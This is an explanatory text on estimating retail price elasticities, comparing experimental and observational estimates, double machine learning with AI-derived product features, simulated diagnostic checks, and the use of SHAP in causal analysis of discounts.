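The disagreement is just as large for grocery prices. Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*, studied a Midwestern grocery chain that set 389,890 random prices on 409 products in 82 stores over 35 weeks. They compared shoppers' responses with estimates from ordinary price changes at 34 other stores. The average elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for a 1% rise in price, was −0.34 in the experiment and −1.97 in the ordinary data. A 10% price cut would reduce revenue by about 7% according to the experimental estimate, but raise it by about 8% according to the estimate from ordinary data. Neither controlling for promotions nor using wholesale prices as an instrument closed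 the gap.

In a 2026 evaluation of Bray and colleagues' paper, a reviewer named Roemheld objected that the experimental figure implies profit opportunities far larger than the industry's margins. An elasticity of −0.34 would mean that the chain could earn more by raising prices almost everywhere. Another reviewer suggested that part of the gap may come from the form of the equation rather than from confounding. However, the experimental figure is close to the result of the Dominick's experiments of the 1990s, in which a 10% price change moved sales by about 3%. Shoppers may also react less to an unannounced price change on the shelf than to an advertised offer, in which case neither number would suit every decision.

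### Recent estimates of price response

In *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026), Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues applied double machine learning to 186,335 weekly price changes for 7,725 clothing and shoe products on Amazon. Much of what affects both price and demand, such as a cardigan's colour, is in the photograph and description, so they used an AI model to turn these into columns of numbers. They related changes in price to changes in sales rank, which removes any fixed difference in quality between products. Using a published estimate of how rank relates to sales, they put the price elasticity at about −1.9. The estimate hardly changed whether they used text, images or other product details as controls.

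They also calculated how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion that a 1% price rise reduces sales by more than 1%. In the worst case, it would have to account for about 13% of the variation in sales rank that the model leaves unexplained, and be equally important on the price side of the calculation. Removing the images and product details from the controls had an effect many times smaller than this. The result is more reassuring about missing product details than about a promotion that starts in the same week as a price cut, because product details barely change from week to week and are a poor guide to how much such an event could matter.

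A test on simulated retail data gives some idea of when these estimates fail. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026) proposes checks that tell a retailer whether to use an estimated price effect, wait for more data or run an experiment. It compared estimated elasticities with the true ones built into the simulation:

| Simulated data | Estimate | True elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.96 | −1.11 |
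| Hidden confounding | −0.10 | −1.19 |
| Prices that barely vary | −0.18 | −0.85 |

When price moved closely with other columns, the median estimate was +0.25, which has the wrong sign. Even with clean data, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 48% of the time. Every estimate from the three difficult kinds of data failed the checks. But with a second, more complex simulator and a boosted model, 98% of the estimates from confounded data passed. A retailer can use such checks to catch some bad estimates, but an estimate can pass them even when there is a hidden confounder.

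### Where SHAP helps in a causal study

Before estimating an effect, an analyst can use SHAP to look for faults in the data. If closing stock dominates the forecast of the same day's sales, the table contains a value that nobody knew when the day began. Double machine learning also produces a model that predicts the discount, and that model's SHAP values show which columns tracked the manager's past decisions. If a promotion code predicts the discount perfectly, it is probably another record of the discount, and controlling for it would leave no variation in the discount to compare with sales.

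Columns that rank high in both the discount model and the sales model are good candidates for confounders. But the rankings, like SHAP's clustered bar chart, don't show whether a column is a confounder or a mediator, so someone who knows the business has to decide. A confounder that ranks low in one model may still matter if it ranks high in the other.

SHAP can also suggest what to test. Greenwell and Schappler describe a consulting project to find out why $30,000 metal ingots were cracking. The team had more than 90 variables, far too many to test one by one. They used a simple predictive model to identify which seemed most important, then confirmed the cause of the cracking with a small randomised trial. A retailer could similarly use a dependence plot to choose which discounts to test in its shops.

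An analyst can also apply SHAP to a model that predicts an effect, such as the extra sales from a discount, instead of total sales. Suppose a randomised test finds that a discount adds 40 cartons on weekend days and 20 on weekdays, and the background data contains equal numbers of each. A model of this effect has a baseline of 30, and the weekend feature has a SHAP value of 10 on weekend days and −10 on weekdays. These values are in extra cartons caused by the discount, so a manager can use them to help decide when to offer it. They don't show that the weekend itself makes the discount work better, because the shop did not randomise the day of the week and weekend shoppers may be different people.
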